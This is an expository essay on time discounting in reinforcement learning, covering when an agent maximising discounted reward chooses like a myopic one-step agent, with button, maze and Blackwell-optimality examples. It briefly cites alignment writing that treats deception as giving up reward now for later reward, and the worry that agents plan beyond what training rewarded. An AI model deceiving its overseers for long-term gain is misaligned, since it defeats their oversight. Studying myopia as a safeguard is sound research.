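# Time discounting and myopic agents: when a discounted sum of rewards acts like a one-step utility function

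## Rewards, discounting and utility functions

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model how people save and borrow. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from numerical rewards, discounting is part of the standard definition of what the program should maximise. An agent (anything that chooses actions) that discounts lightly will accept a loss today for a larger gain much later. A myopic agent, at the other extreme, compares actions only by their immediate rewards.

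Some agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards always choose the action a myopic agent would choose. A score for the present action then predicts their choices as well as the full sum does. When this happens is a mathematical question with fairly clean answers. It also matters in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception as a way of giving up reward now for more reward later. On that view, a myopic agent would seem to have no reason to deceive, because it gives no weight to later rewards.

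### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. After each action it receives a reward, which is always a single number. It gets 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. What happens next may involve chance, but the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For this Markov property to hold, the state must include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future.

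A step is one round of state, action and reward. Steps have no fixed length, and the chapter's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. For a language model, a step could be one token (a word or a piece of one), a whole answer or a long plan, so "the agent looks one step ahead" has a clear meaning only once a step has been defined. An episode is a series of steps with an end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, and the next episode starts afresh. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives an action or a probability for each action in every state.

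What the agent maximises is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received three steps later counts as 7.29. If γ is below 1 and no reward is larger than some maximum M, the return cannot exceed M/(1−γ), even if the rewards never end.

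The discount factor γ can also represent risk. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), the agent has a probability of 1−γ at every step of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. A reward k steps ahead then arrives with probability γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted sum. The economist John Rae made a similar connection in 1834, when he called sailors and soldiers "prodigals" and attributed their prodigality to their dangerous lives, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*.

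Two more quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts well from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. (Both also exist for an arbitrary policy; the star in V* and Q* marks the best one.) The Bellman optimality equation, which *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) states in compact form, ties them together:

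$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. The second term accounts for all later rewards. A one-step utility depends only on the current state and action, and r(s, a) is the simplest example. A one-step agent, also called myopic or greedy, picks the action with the highest one-step utility. If that utility is r(s, a), the agent acts like one that maximises the discounted sum of rewards whenever removing the second term doesn't change which action has the highest value.

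### A discounted sum is already a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave "utility function" its modern technical sense in the 1940s. They started from preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four conditions that such preferences must meet:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent.
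- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, defined on outcomes, such that the decision maker always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale.

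Nothing in the theorem limits what counts as an outcome. It can be a piece of fruit, or it can be an entire history of observations and actions, which is the case that Bowling and colleagues study. They add a fifth condition. Take two possible continuations and put the same transition t, one observation and one action, in front of both. The strength of preference between the two must then shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. With this condition in place the utility of a history that begins with t and goes on with h has to be

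$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying the formula to h, and so on through the history, gives the discounted sum of rewards if γ is constant. The four older conditions alone do not guarantee this form. They let one define a "reward" as the change in utility when a history grows by one transition, but that reward may depend on everything that came before. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derive a similar form from memoryless preferences, with a reward for each transition and a multiplier on the future return. A plain sum of rewards requires an even stronger constraint.

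So discounting is compatible with having a utility function. An agent that maximises expected discounted return has a utility function in the full von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, defined over whole streams of rewards. This leaves open whether a function of the present state and action would yield the same choices.

There are two trivial ways to find a one-step utility function that reproduces the behavior of an agent maximizing a discounted sum of rewards. The first is to use Q*, the optimal action-value function, which depends only on the present state and action. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) treats it as well known that an agent that picks the action with the highest Q* at every step acts optimally over the whole future. But finding Q* requires solving the long-run problem first. The second is to score 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else. *Open Problems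 with Myopia* concedes that in this degenerate sense some myopic utility function fits any sequence of actions. The claim that a discounted sum acts like a one-step utility function therefore has content only if that function is specified beforehand, and the natural first candidate is the immediate reward.

### Where exponential discounting comes from

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is one of many ways to give future rewards less weight. The method goes back to a short article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much a person gains from extra income, not to study discounting. He proposed to infer this gain from how the person spreads spending over time, which required a common scale for satisfaction at different dates. For simplicity, he took the discount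 rate to be constant "in the first instance", and he did not go on to relax this assumption. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its resemblance to the familiar compound interest formula.

Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting a firmer foundation. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) sets out conditions on the ranking of endless consumption programmes and derives impatience from them, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utility for gambles. The two conditions that matter most here are independence between periods and stationarity. Independence means that how someone trades off today against tomorrow does not depend on what comes later. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde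 and Wakker, 2008), which repairs some technical faults in the original proof, explains stationarity as the condition that if two programmes have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their ranking. *The Koopmans Axiomatization* (HET Website) gives the example that, under stationarity, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

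In outline, stationarity forces a constant discount factor as follows. Suppose independence has already given us a weighted sum, with weights w₀, w₁ and so on for successive periods. Suppose also that a person is indifferent between a extra units of utility in period k and b extra units in period k+1. Then wₖa = wₖ₊₁b. Under stationarity, the same indifference holds for every k, so the ratio wₖ₊₁/wₖ is constant. If we call this ratio γ and set w₀ = 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

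Both conditions are doubtful as descriptions of human psychology. Independence implies that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight does not depend on where they ate last night, and Frederick and colleagues quote Koopmans himself as unwilling to claim that it is very realistic. For myopic agents, it matters more that the conditions allow any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ = 0.05 satisfies them as fully as one with γ = 0.99. The myopic agent also does not change its mind as time passes, because, as Samuelson had already noticed, someone who discounts at a constant rate will stick to a plan when they reconsider it halfway through.

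A discount factor of exactly 0 breaks stationarity. An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent between any two streams that share their first reward, but if that reward is dropped from both, the agent may strictly prefer one of the remaining streams. The completely myopic agent therefore lies just outside Koopmans's system, although it fits within that of Bowling and colleagues, which allows a factor of 0.

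In an older view, which Frederick and colleagues trace to William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert, people care only about how they feel now, and they save because the prospect of later enjoyment is pleasant now. This view needs no weights on the future. In the terms used here, it describes one-step agents whose one-step utility already depends on the future they expect.

### Factor, rate and a button

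Economists usually express impatience as a discount rate ρ, and convert it with γ = 1/(1+ρ), or equivalently ρ = (1−γ)/γ. A high rate is thus a low factor. Writers on machine learning do not keep the two apart. *The many faces of optimism* calls γ itself the discount rate, and *Open Problems with Myopia* defines its short-sighted agents as those with "a time discount rate of zero", by which it means γ = 0. To an economist a rate of zero means γ = 1, which is perfect patience. (Symbols are no safer guide: Bleichrodt and colleagues write ρ for the factor.)

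*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with an agent that can press a button. In the version used from here on, pressing gives a reward of 1 now and −10 at the next step, while not pressing gives 0 at both. A one-step agent presses, since 1 is more than 0. An agent that maximises the discounted return values pressing at 1 − 10γ, so it presses if γ is below 0.1, is indifferent at 0.1, and doesn't press above that.

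A discount factor of γ < 0.1 corresponds to a discount rate ρ above 9, or more than 900% per step. Pressing the button is like borrowing 1 and repaying 10, which is 900% interest, so it is worthwhile only for an agent whose discount rate is higher than that. If γ is read as the probability of surviving to the next step, the agent has a more than 90% chance of dying before it has to repay.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ per step | Worth of a press, 1 − 10γ | Best choice |
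|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −9 | leave it |
| 0.99 | about 1% | −8.9 | leave it |
| 0.9 | about 11% | −8 | leave it |
| 0.5 | 100% | −4 | leave it |
| 0.1 | 900% | 0 | either |
| 0.05 | 1,900% | +0.5 | press |
| 0 | infinite | +1 | press |

The threshold stays the same if the button is there at every step. The state must then record whether the agent pressed it last time, because a bill of 10 may be due. That bill falls due whatever the agent does now, so the value of a state with a bill is simply 10 less than the value of a state without one. Put this into the Bellman equation, and in either state

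$$Q^*(\text{press}) - Q^*(\text{leave}) = 1 + \gamma\,(-10) = 1 - 10\gamma.$$

An agent with γ = 0.05 therefore keeps pressing the button forever. It gets a reward of 1 at the first step and −9 at every later step, and it values this stream of rewards at about +0.53, more than the 0 it would get by never pressing the button.

The 1 in this formula is the reward gap, Δ, which is the difference in immediate reward between the best and second-best actions. The 10 is the later loss from taking the action with the higher immediate reward. In general, too, the agent's choice depends on how Δ compares with the discounted later loss. The length of the delay matters as much as the discount factor. If a step is a day and the loss comes after a year, an agent with γ = 0.99 also presses, because the discounted loss is 10 × 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.26, which is less than the gap of 1.

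### Three uses of "myopic"

People apply the word "myopic" to an objective, to a training process and to an agent's own reasoning, often without saying which.

As a property of the objective, myopia concerns the discount factor and its effects. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) describes myopic discount factors, value functions and policies, and judges them against Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. By that standard, a discount factor can be too low even when it is far from 0. Denis focuses on long problems with rare rewards, where even 0.99 may be too low. At that discount factor, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 now, so almost any small reward nearby outweighs it.

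Myopic training adjusts each step using only the reward or loss of that step. In the button example, it attributes the +1 to the press and the loss of 10 to the agent's next action. Much of reinforcement learning is less short-sighted and adds up reward over an episode. Such a process can give full weight to every reward within the episode and still ignore everything after it. For this reason, *Open Problems with Myopia* has the button take away 10 points in the next episode, whereas the version above takes them away at the next step. A reader who asked whether "episode" was a mistake was told that it was essential to the example. Episodes are normally independent of each other, so an agent that cares about later ones has no way to act on that concern. The button lets an action in one episode affect reward in the next, so the agent's choice can show whether it cares about later episodes.

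The third use concerns how the agent chooses internally, which *Open Problems with Myopia* calls myopic cognition. The essay uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent internally tries to maximise. Neither the objective nor the training determines whether an agent's cognition is myopic. A simple table of action values, learned at γ = 0.99, will leave the button alone, but it chooses by looking up two numbers, without forecasting anything. Alignment researchers worry about the opposite mismatch, in which an agent looks further ahead than its training ever rewarded. The essay says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

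## How heavily the future must be discounted

In the button example, one line of algebra showed that an agent presses the button if its discount factor is below the exact threshold of 0.1. In most problems, finding the exact threshold requires solving the long-run problem first, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. A cautious threshold can be calculated from the rewards alone, using only the reward gap Δ and the range R between the highest and lowest possible reward.

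### The gap bound

Suppose that action a has the highest immediate reward in some state and that every other action pays at least Δ less. Another action, b, can then be better only because of what comes later. At each later step, the reward that follows b can exceed the reward that follows a by at most R. The whole later advantage of b is therefore at most

$$\gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \gamma^3 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}.$$

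If Δ is larger than this sum, nothing that happens later can make up for the immediate loss, and a is the best choice in the long run too. Solving for γ gives

$$\gamma < \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + R}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \rho > \frac{R}{\Delta}.$$

If an agent meets this condition for the smallest gap in any state, it acts like a one-step agent in every state. The argument depends on a limit on how much two continuations can differ. Lefebvre and Durand (2024) use the same limit in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, where the values of two states differ by at most Rmax/(1−γ) if rewards lie between 0 and Rmax.

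For the button, rewards run from 1 (a press with no bill due) down to −10 (no press and a bill due), so R is 11, and the gap Δ is 1. The bound is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083, while the exact threshold is 0.1. In terms of discount rates, the bound requires more than 1,100% per step, although any rate above 900% is enough.

The bound is conservative because it assumes the worst continuation that the range permits, in which a press reduces reward by 11 at every later step, whereas a real press reduces it by 10 only once. At γ = 1/12, the assumed losses have a discounted total of exactly 1, and the real loss has a discounted value of 0.83. The difference is small here because such heavy discounting leaves little weight on anything after the next step, but it grows if the loss comes later. With a loss ten steps after the press, the exact threshold rises to about 0.79, while R, Δ and the bound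 stay the same.

Even so, no tighter bound follows from R and Δ alone. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) constructs problems in which one action leads to a state that gives a high reward forever, and every other action leads to a state that gives a lower one forever. The discounted future rewards then differ by γ/(1−γ) times the difference between the two rewards. If these are the highest and lowest rewards in the problem, the bound is exact.

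The gap Δ cannot exceed the range R, so Δ/(Δ+R) is at most one half. The bound therefore guarantees nothing when γ is above 0.5, whatever the rewards. Discount factors in practice are usually well above 0.5. Lefebvre and Durand observe that early practitioners tended to use large discount factors in simulated environments, and Denis notes that γ = 0 is rare in the literature.

The bound can be improved if we know something about how actions affect the next state. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies features of a problem that limit the harm from looking only a short way ahead. One of them, which Lefebvre and Durand call the action variation δ, is the most that changing the action can alter the probabilities of the next state, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. It runs from 0 to 2. Two continuations then differ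 by at most δ/2 times the earlier limit, and the bound becomes Δ/(Δ + δR/2). If the button triggers its bill only 10% of the time, δ is 0.2 and the bound rises from 0.08 to 0.48. (Pressing is actually best for every γ below 1, since it is worth 1 − γ.) If δ is 0, actions don't influence later states, so the discount factor has no effect on which action is best.

For some families of problems there are sharper conditions. Liu, Wang and Chen (2011), in *On Optimality of Greedy Policy for a Class of Standard Reward Function*, consider a device that picks k out of N radio channels at each step and earns 1 if at least one of them is free. A free channel stays free with probability p₁₁ and a busy one becomes free with the lower probability p₀₁. The greedy policy is to pick the k channels most likely to be free now. If the channels' initial chances of being free lie between p₀₁ and p₁₁, this policy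 is also best in the long run whenever

$$\gamma \le \frac{(1-p_{11})^{k-1}}{(1-p_{01})^{k-1}\,\big(1-(1-p_{11})^{N-k-1}\big)}.$$

When the device senses two channels out of five, with p₁₁ = 0.8 and p₀₁ = 0.4, the limit on the discount factor is about 0.35. Lowering p₁₁ to 0.6 raises the limit to about 0.79. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) explains why the limit is higher when the two probabilities are close. If the device leaves two channels alone, the difference between their chances of being free is multiplied by p₁₁ − p₀₁ at every step. When that factor is 0.2, only a fifth of the difference remains after one step, so a non-greedy choice has little to gain later.

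### Ties and distant rewards

When actions tie for the highest immediate reward, the gap Δ and the bound are both 0, so no positive discount factor is low enough to guarantee one-step behaviour.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and opening either gives no immediate reward. The first door leads to a reward of 5 at the next step, and the second leads to no reward. The first door is therefore worth 5γ and the second 0, so an agent with γ = 0.000001 chooses the first door, as does an agent with γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent. So the limit of an agent's behaviour as γ shrinks towards 0 can differ from its behaviour at γ = 0.

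As γ shrinks toward zero, the agent's preferences approach a kind of alphabetical order. The difference in return between two plans is d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ and so on, where each d is the difference in expected reward at that step. If γ is small enough, the first nonzero d determines which plan the agent prefers. The agent compares immediate rewards, breaks ties by the next rewards, and breaks remaining ties by the ones after that, whereas a one-step agent compares only immediate rewards.

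Ties in immediate reward are normal when rewards are sparse. In a game of chess where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, almost every move ties with every other. In a deterministic maze, suppose the only reward is 1 at the exit, ten steps away by the shortest route. With γ = 0.1, the shortest route is worth 10⁻¹⁰ and a route one step longer is worth 10⁻¹¹. The first value is ten times the second, so an agent that calculates exactly takes the shortest route, as it would with any other γ strictly between 0 and 1. Even with γ = 0.1, the agent plans ten steps ahead, and it appears to an observer to do so.

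A learned agent may well behave differently from an exact planner, because it works with estimates. At γ = 0.1 the two routes differ in value by about 10⁻¹⁰. If the agent's estimates are off by one part in a million, it can't reliably tell which route is better until it is about five steps from the exit. At γ = 0.99 the same routes are worth 0.904 and 0.895, and the difference is a hundred million times larger. So heavy discounting can make a learned agent short-sighted even in a problem where it doesn't change an exact planner's choices.

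### Gambles over time

Heavy discounting also changes which risks an agent takes. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 with certainty in three steps, or try a shortcut that reaches it in one step with a probability of 20% and otherwise ends with nothing. The sure route is worth γ³ and the shortcut 0.2γ, so the shortcut is better when γ is below √0.2, or about 0.447. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes the sure route, which it values at 0.97 against 0.20 for the shortcut. With γ = 0.1, the values fall to 0.001 and 0.02, and the agent takes the shortcut.

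The gamble is less reckless than it looks if γ is the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.447 then has only a 20% chance of surviving the two extra steps of the sure route, so that route is risky too.

A discounting agent also prefers an uncertain arrival time to a certain one with the same average delay. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives either at step 3 for certain, or at step 1 or step 5 depending on a coin toss. At γ = 0.5 the certain date is worth 0.125 and the coin toss 0.266, because the agent gains much more from an early arrival than it loses from a late one. At γ = 0.99 both are worth about 0.970, so the agent is nearly indifferent. Lowering the discount factor to make an agent more cautious about the long term may therefore make it less cautious about the next step.

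### Effective horizon and the length of a step

It is often useful to convert a discount factor into a number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a constant γ, rewards from k steps ahead onwards carry a fraction γᵏ of the total weight, so the horizon is the smallest k for which γᵏ is at most ε. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes this horizon as how far ahead an agent can plan while taking into account a proportion 1−ε of the available return.

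There are other conventions. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, stops where half of the weight is left, and planning programs often use 1/(1−γ). The three give quite different numbers:

| Discount factor γ | Horizon at ε = 1% | Horizon at ε = 50% | 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 693 | 1,000 |

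"An effective horizon of 100 steps" can thus mean γ = 0.99 or something nearer 0.955, depending on who is writing.

Whichever convention applies, rewards beyond the horizon get little weight but can still affect choices. The agent in the maze has a horizon of two steps at the 1% level, yet it heads for an exit ten steps away because there is no nearer reward. A later reward can also affect the choice if it is large enough. At γ = 0.1, a reward of 1,000 two steps ahead is worth 10 now. The horizon is a good guide to behaviour only when rewards are frequent and of similar size.

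Also, no fixed amount of lookahead is enough for every task. Hutter's example is that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

These numbers are meaningful only once the length of a step is fixed. At γ = 0.99, the 1% horizon is 459 steps, which is less than eight minutes if a step is one second and about fifteen months if it is one day. An agent with γ = 0.1 per year has a horizon of two years, so it is far more patient than an agent with γ = 0.999 per second, whose horizon is 77 minutes.

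If the length of a time step changes, the discount factor must change too to keep the same preferences. If one long step contains n short ones, each with factor γ, the factor for the long step is γⁿ. For a language model whose answers are 500 tokens long, a factor of 0.99 per token amounts to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, per answer, so an agent that is patient from token to token almost ignores the next answer. A factor of 0.99 per answer corresponds to about 0.99998 per token. The gap bound also changes, because the rewards within a long step add up, which changes Δ and R.

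### Weights that do not shrink at a constant rate

The discounting described so far cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion for each extra step of delay. People don't seem to discount that way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next.

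A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has weight 1/(1+κt). A larger κ means more impatience. With κ = 0.2, the two payments are worth:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, one day later | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | wait |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | either |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | take the $100 |

Five days before the first payment, the person changes their mind, because one more day of delay reduces a reward's value by 17% if the reward is due today but by less than 3% if it is due in 30 days. With a constant γ, the person always compares 100 with 110γ, so their preference never reverses.

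The gap bound also holds for other discount weights if one replaces γ/(1−γ) with the total weight of all later steps divided by the weight of the present step. The immediate choice is safe if Δ is larger than R times this ratio. With constant discounting, the ratio is finite, and it is below 1 if γ is below one half. With hyperbolic discounting, the ratio is infinite, because the sum 1/(1+κ) + 1/(1+2κ) + 1/(1+3κ) + ... grows without limit for any κ. A small loss that repeats forever then outweighs any immediate gain, so an agent can strongly prefer now to the next step and still not act like a one-step agent.

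An agent that changes its mind can also do worse than one that never looks ahead. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) gives an everyday example of changing one's mind, in which someone plans to do a task in two hours, then an hour later again plans to do it in two hours. Lattimore and Hutter construct an extreme case in which an agent can claim a prize or wait at each step, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Suppose the agent gives full weight to the present and next rewards and none to anything later. At the first step it can get 1/2 now or 2/3 next, so it waits. At the second step it can get 2/3 now or 3/4 next, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing.

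A one-step agent takes the 1/2 immediately. An agent with γ = 0.9 values claiming at the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it claims 3/4 at the third. One extra step of foresight therefore makes the agent worse off than either no foresight or foresight that fades gradually. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games have such rewards. They also prove that cutting off a constant-rate discount at some depth does little harm if the depth is large.

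An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for this by treating its future selves as other players in a game. In the prize example, two patterns are stable, with the agent claiming either at every odd step or at every even step it might reach. Under the second pattern, the agent waits once, expecting to claim at step two, and gets 2/3.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955, as Lattimore and Hutter recount, that an agent whose weights depend only on the delay avoids such changes of plan only if it discounts by a constant factor per step. Their own theorem covers weights that also depend on the agent's age. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it uses later are proportional to the weights it started with. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, so an agent that counts all rewards up to step 1,000 and none after it will never revise a plan.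 It still becomes increasingly short-sighted as the end approaches, and at step 1,000 it is a one-step agent.

Hutter studies the opposite case, in which the agent grows more patient with age. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent at step k has half of its remaining weight within the next k steps. All later rewards together count as much as the present one at step 1, and ten times as much at step 10. This agent never goes back on a plan. Hutter finds the scheme appealing because people aged k years usually don't plan more than about the next k years.

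### When more patience stops mattering

At the other end of the scale, raising γ eventually stops making a difference. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy, one that stays best for all γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof:

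1. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between the values of two policies is then also such a ratio. Unless it is always zero, it is zero for only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and it is enough to consider these. So there is a last value of γ at which any comparison between two of them changes.
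4. Above that value, whichever policy is best stays best.

The discount factors from 0 up to 1 therefore fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) remarks. The button problem has two segments, which meet at 0.1, so an agent with γ = 0.2 behaves exactly as patiently as one with γ = 0.9999. By the same argument, the optimal policy in the lowest segment is the one-step policy or, where rewards tie, the alphabetical one.

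In between, raising the discount factor γ doesn't always move behaviour further from the one-step choice. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 now, −5 at the next step and +5 at the step after that. The discounted value of a press is 1 − 5γ + 5γ², which is positive when γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72. A one-step agent therefore presses, an agent with γ = 0.5 doesn't, and an agent with γ = 0.9 does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that separate intervals of γ can share an optimal policy in this way. An agent that makes the one-step choice therefore doesn't necessarily have a low discount factor.

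The Blackwell discount factor, as Grand-Clément and Petrik call it, is the threshold above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. If the original button led to a loss of 1.001 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.999, and with arbitrary rewards it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Limits below 1 exist if the rewards are whole numbers of bounded size and the probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tighten these limits in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* by comparing policies that differ in only one state. They also report earlier results that 1/(1−γ) at the threshold can be of the order of 2 to the power n/3 in a problem with n states. With 60 states that is about a million, which means a discount factor of roughly 0.999999. The time needed to compute an optimal policy grows with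 1/(1−γ), so a Blackwell optimal policy can take very long to find.

### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

An agent with a long-term goal may do better by planning over a shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor in the goal, which is used to measure how well the agent does, from the one used in planning, which the designer may choose freely. If the planner has a perfect model, the only reason to lower its discount factor is to save computing time, but if it learned the model from limited data, a lower factor can also lead to better results by the original measure.

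Their explanation is overfitting, in which a program picks up accidents of its data along with the real pattern. For fixed rewards, consider the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, this set contains only the one-step policy. As γ rises, the set gains policies and loses none. For γ close to 1, unless every state offers the highest reward, it has at least Aˢ⁻² members, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a high γ therefore has many policies to choose from, and errors in its model can lead it to choose a bad one. By the gap bound, the set still has only one member when γ is below Δ/(Δ+R), where Δ is the smallest gap in any state, so no error in the transition probabilities can change what the planner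 does.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from planning with a factor γ when the true factor is γₑ and the planner has seen n samples of each action in each state. With a probability of at least 1−δ (here δ is the permitted chance of failure), the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

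where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of impatience, which falls as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the cost of a wrong model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. Some value in between gives the lowest total.

The formula is of little use for predicting actual losses. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the maximum reward, and no policy can lose more than 100 times the maximum reward. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with ten steps of random actions per trajectory. The planner built a model from each data set, planned with various values of γ, and then acted in the true problem, where the discount factor was 0.99.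 Performance was best at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same pattern.

Later work extends the result beyond planning with an explicit model. Temporal-difference methods learn values by adjusting each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several of these methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding the kind of penalty term statisticians use against overfitting. How much lowering γ helps depends on the size and distribution of the data. Lefebvre and Durand find support for shorter horizons, especially where the agent can't observe the full state, as in most practical problems.

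*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* adds that a discount factor below the Blackwell discount factor is likely to help learning algorithms when rewards are sparse. Such a factor can still be far above 0.1, so this need not conflict with the maze result, in which a learned agent with γ = 0.1 lost its way.

An agent's goal and its planning can use different discount factors, which makes it harder to infer the goal from behaviour. A system whose goal has a discount factor of 0.99 may plan with 0.6 because its model of the environment is poor, and its best planning horizon grows as the model improves. Short-sighted choices early in learning are therefore weak evidence that the goal itself is short-sighted.

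## Problems in which the one-step choice is also the best long-run choice

A patient agent with a perfect model can still choose exactly like a one-step agent if looking ahead would not increase its discounted sum of rewards. The structure of the problem then explains the agent's choices, however high its discount factor is.

### When actions do not affect what comes next

Suppose a baker decides every morning how many loaves to bake and throws away whatever is left at night. Baking too many wastes flour and baking too few loses sales, but neither affects the next day. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (Mansourifard, Javidi and Krishnamachari, 2017) mentions this case from research on perishable stock. If each day's demand is independent of demand on other days, the policy that minimises today's expected cost is also the best long-run policy.

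The Bellman equation gives the reason. If actions do not influence the next state, the expected value of that state is some number C(s) that is the same for every action. For any two actions a and b,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \big[r(s,a) + \gamma C(s)\big] - \big[r(s,b) + \gamma C(s)\big] = r(s,a) - r(s,b).$$

Future rewards cancel out when the baker's options are compared, so the best choice does not depend on γ. The one-step choice is best at γ = 0.1 and at γ = 0.999, however small the reward gap, whereas the gap bound gave no guarantee for γ above 0.5. An observer therefore cannot tell from the baker's choices how patient the baker is.

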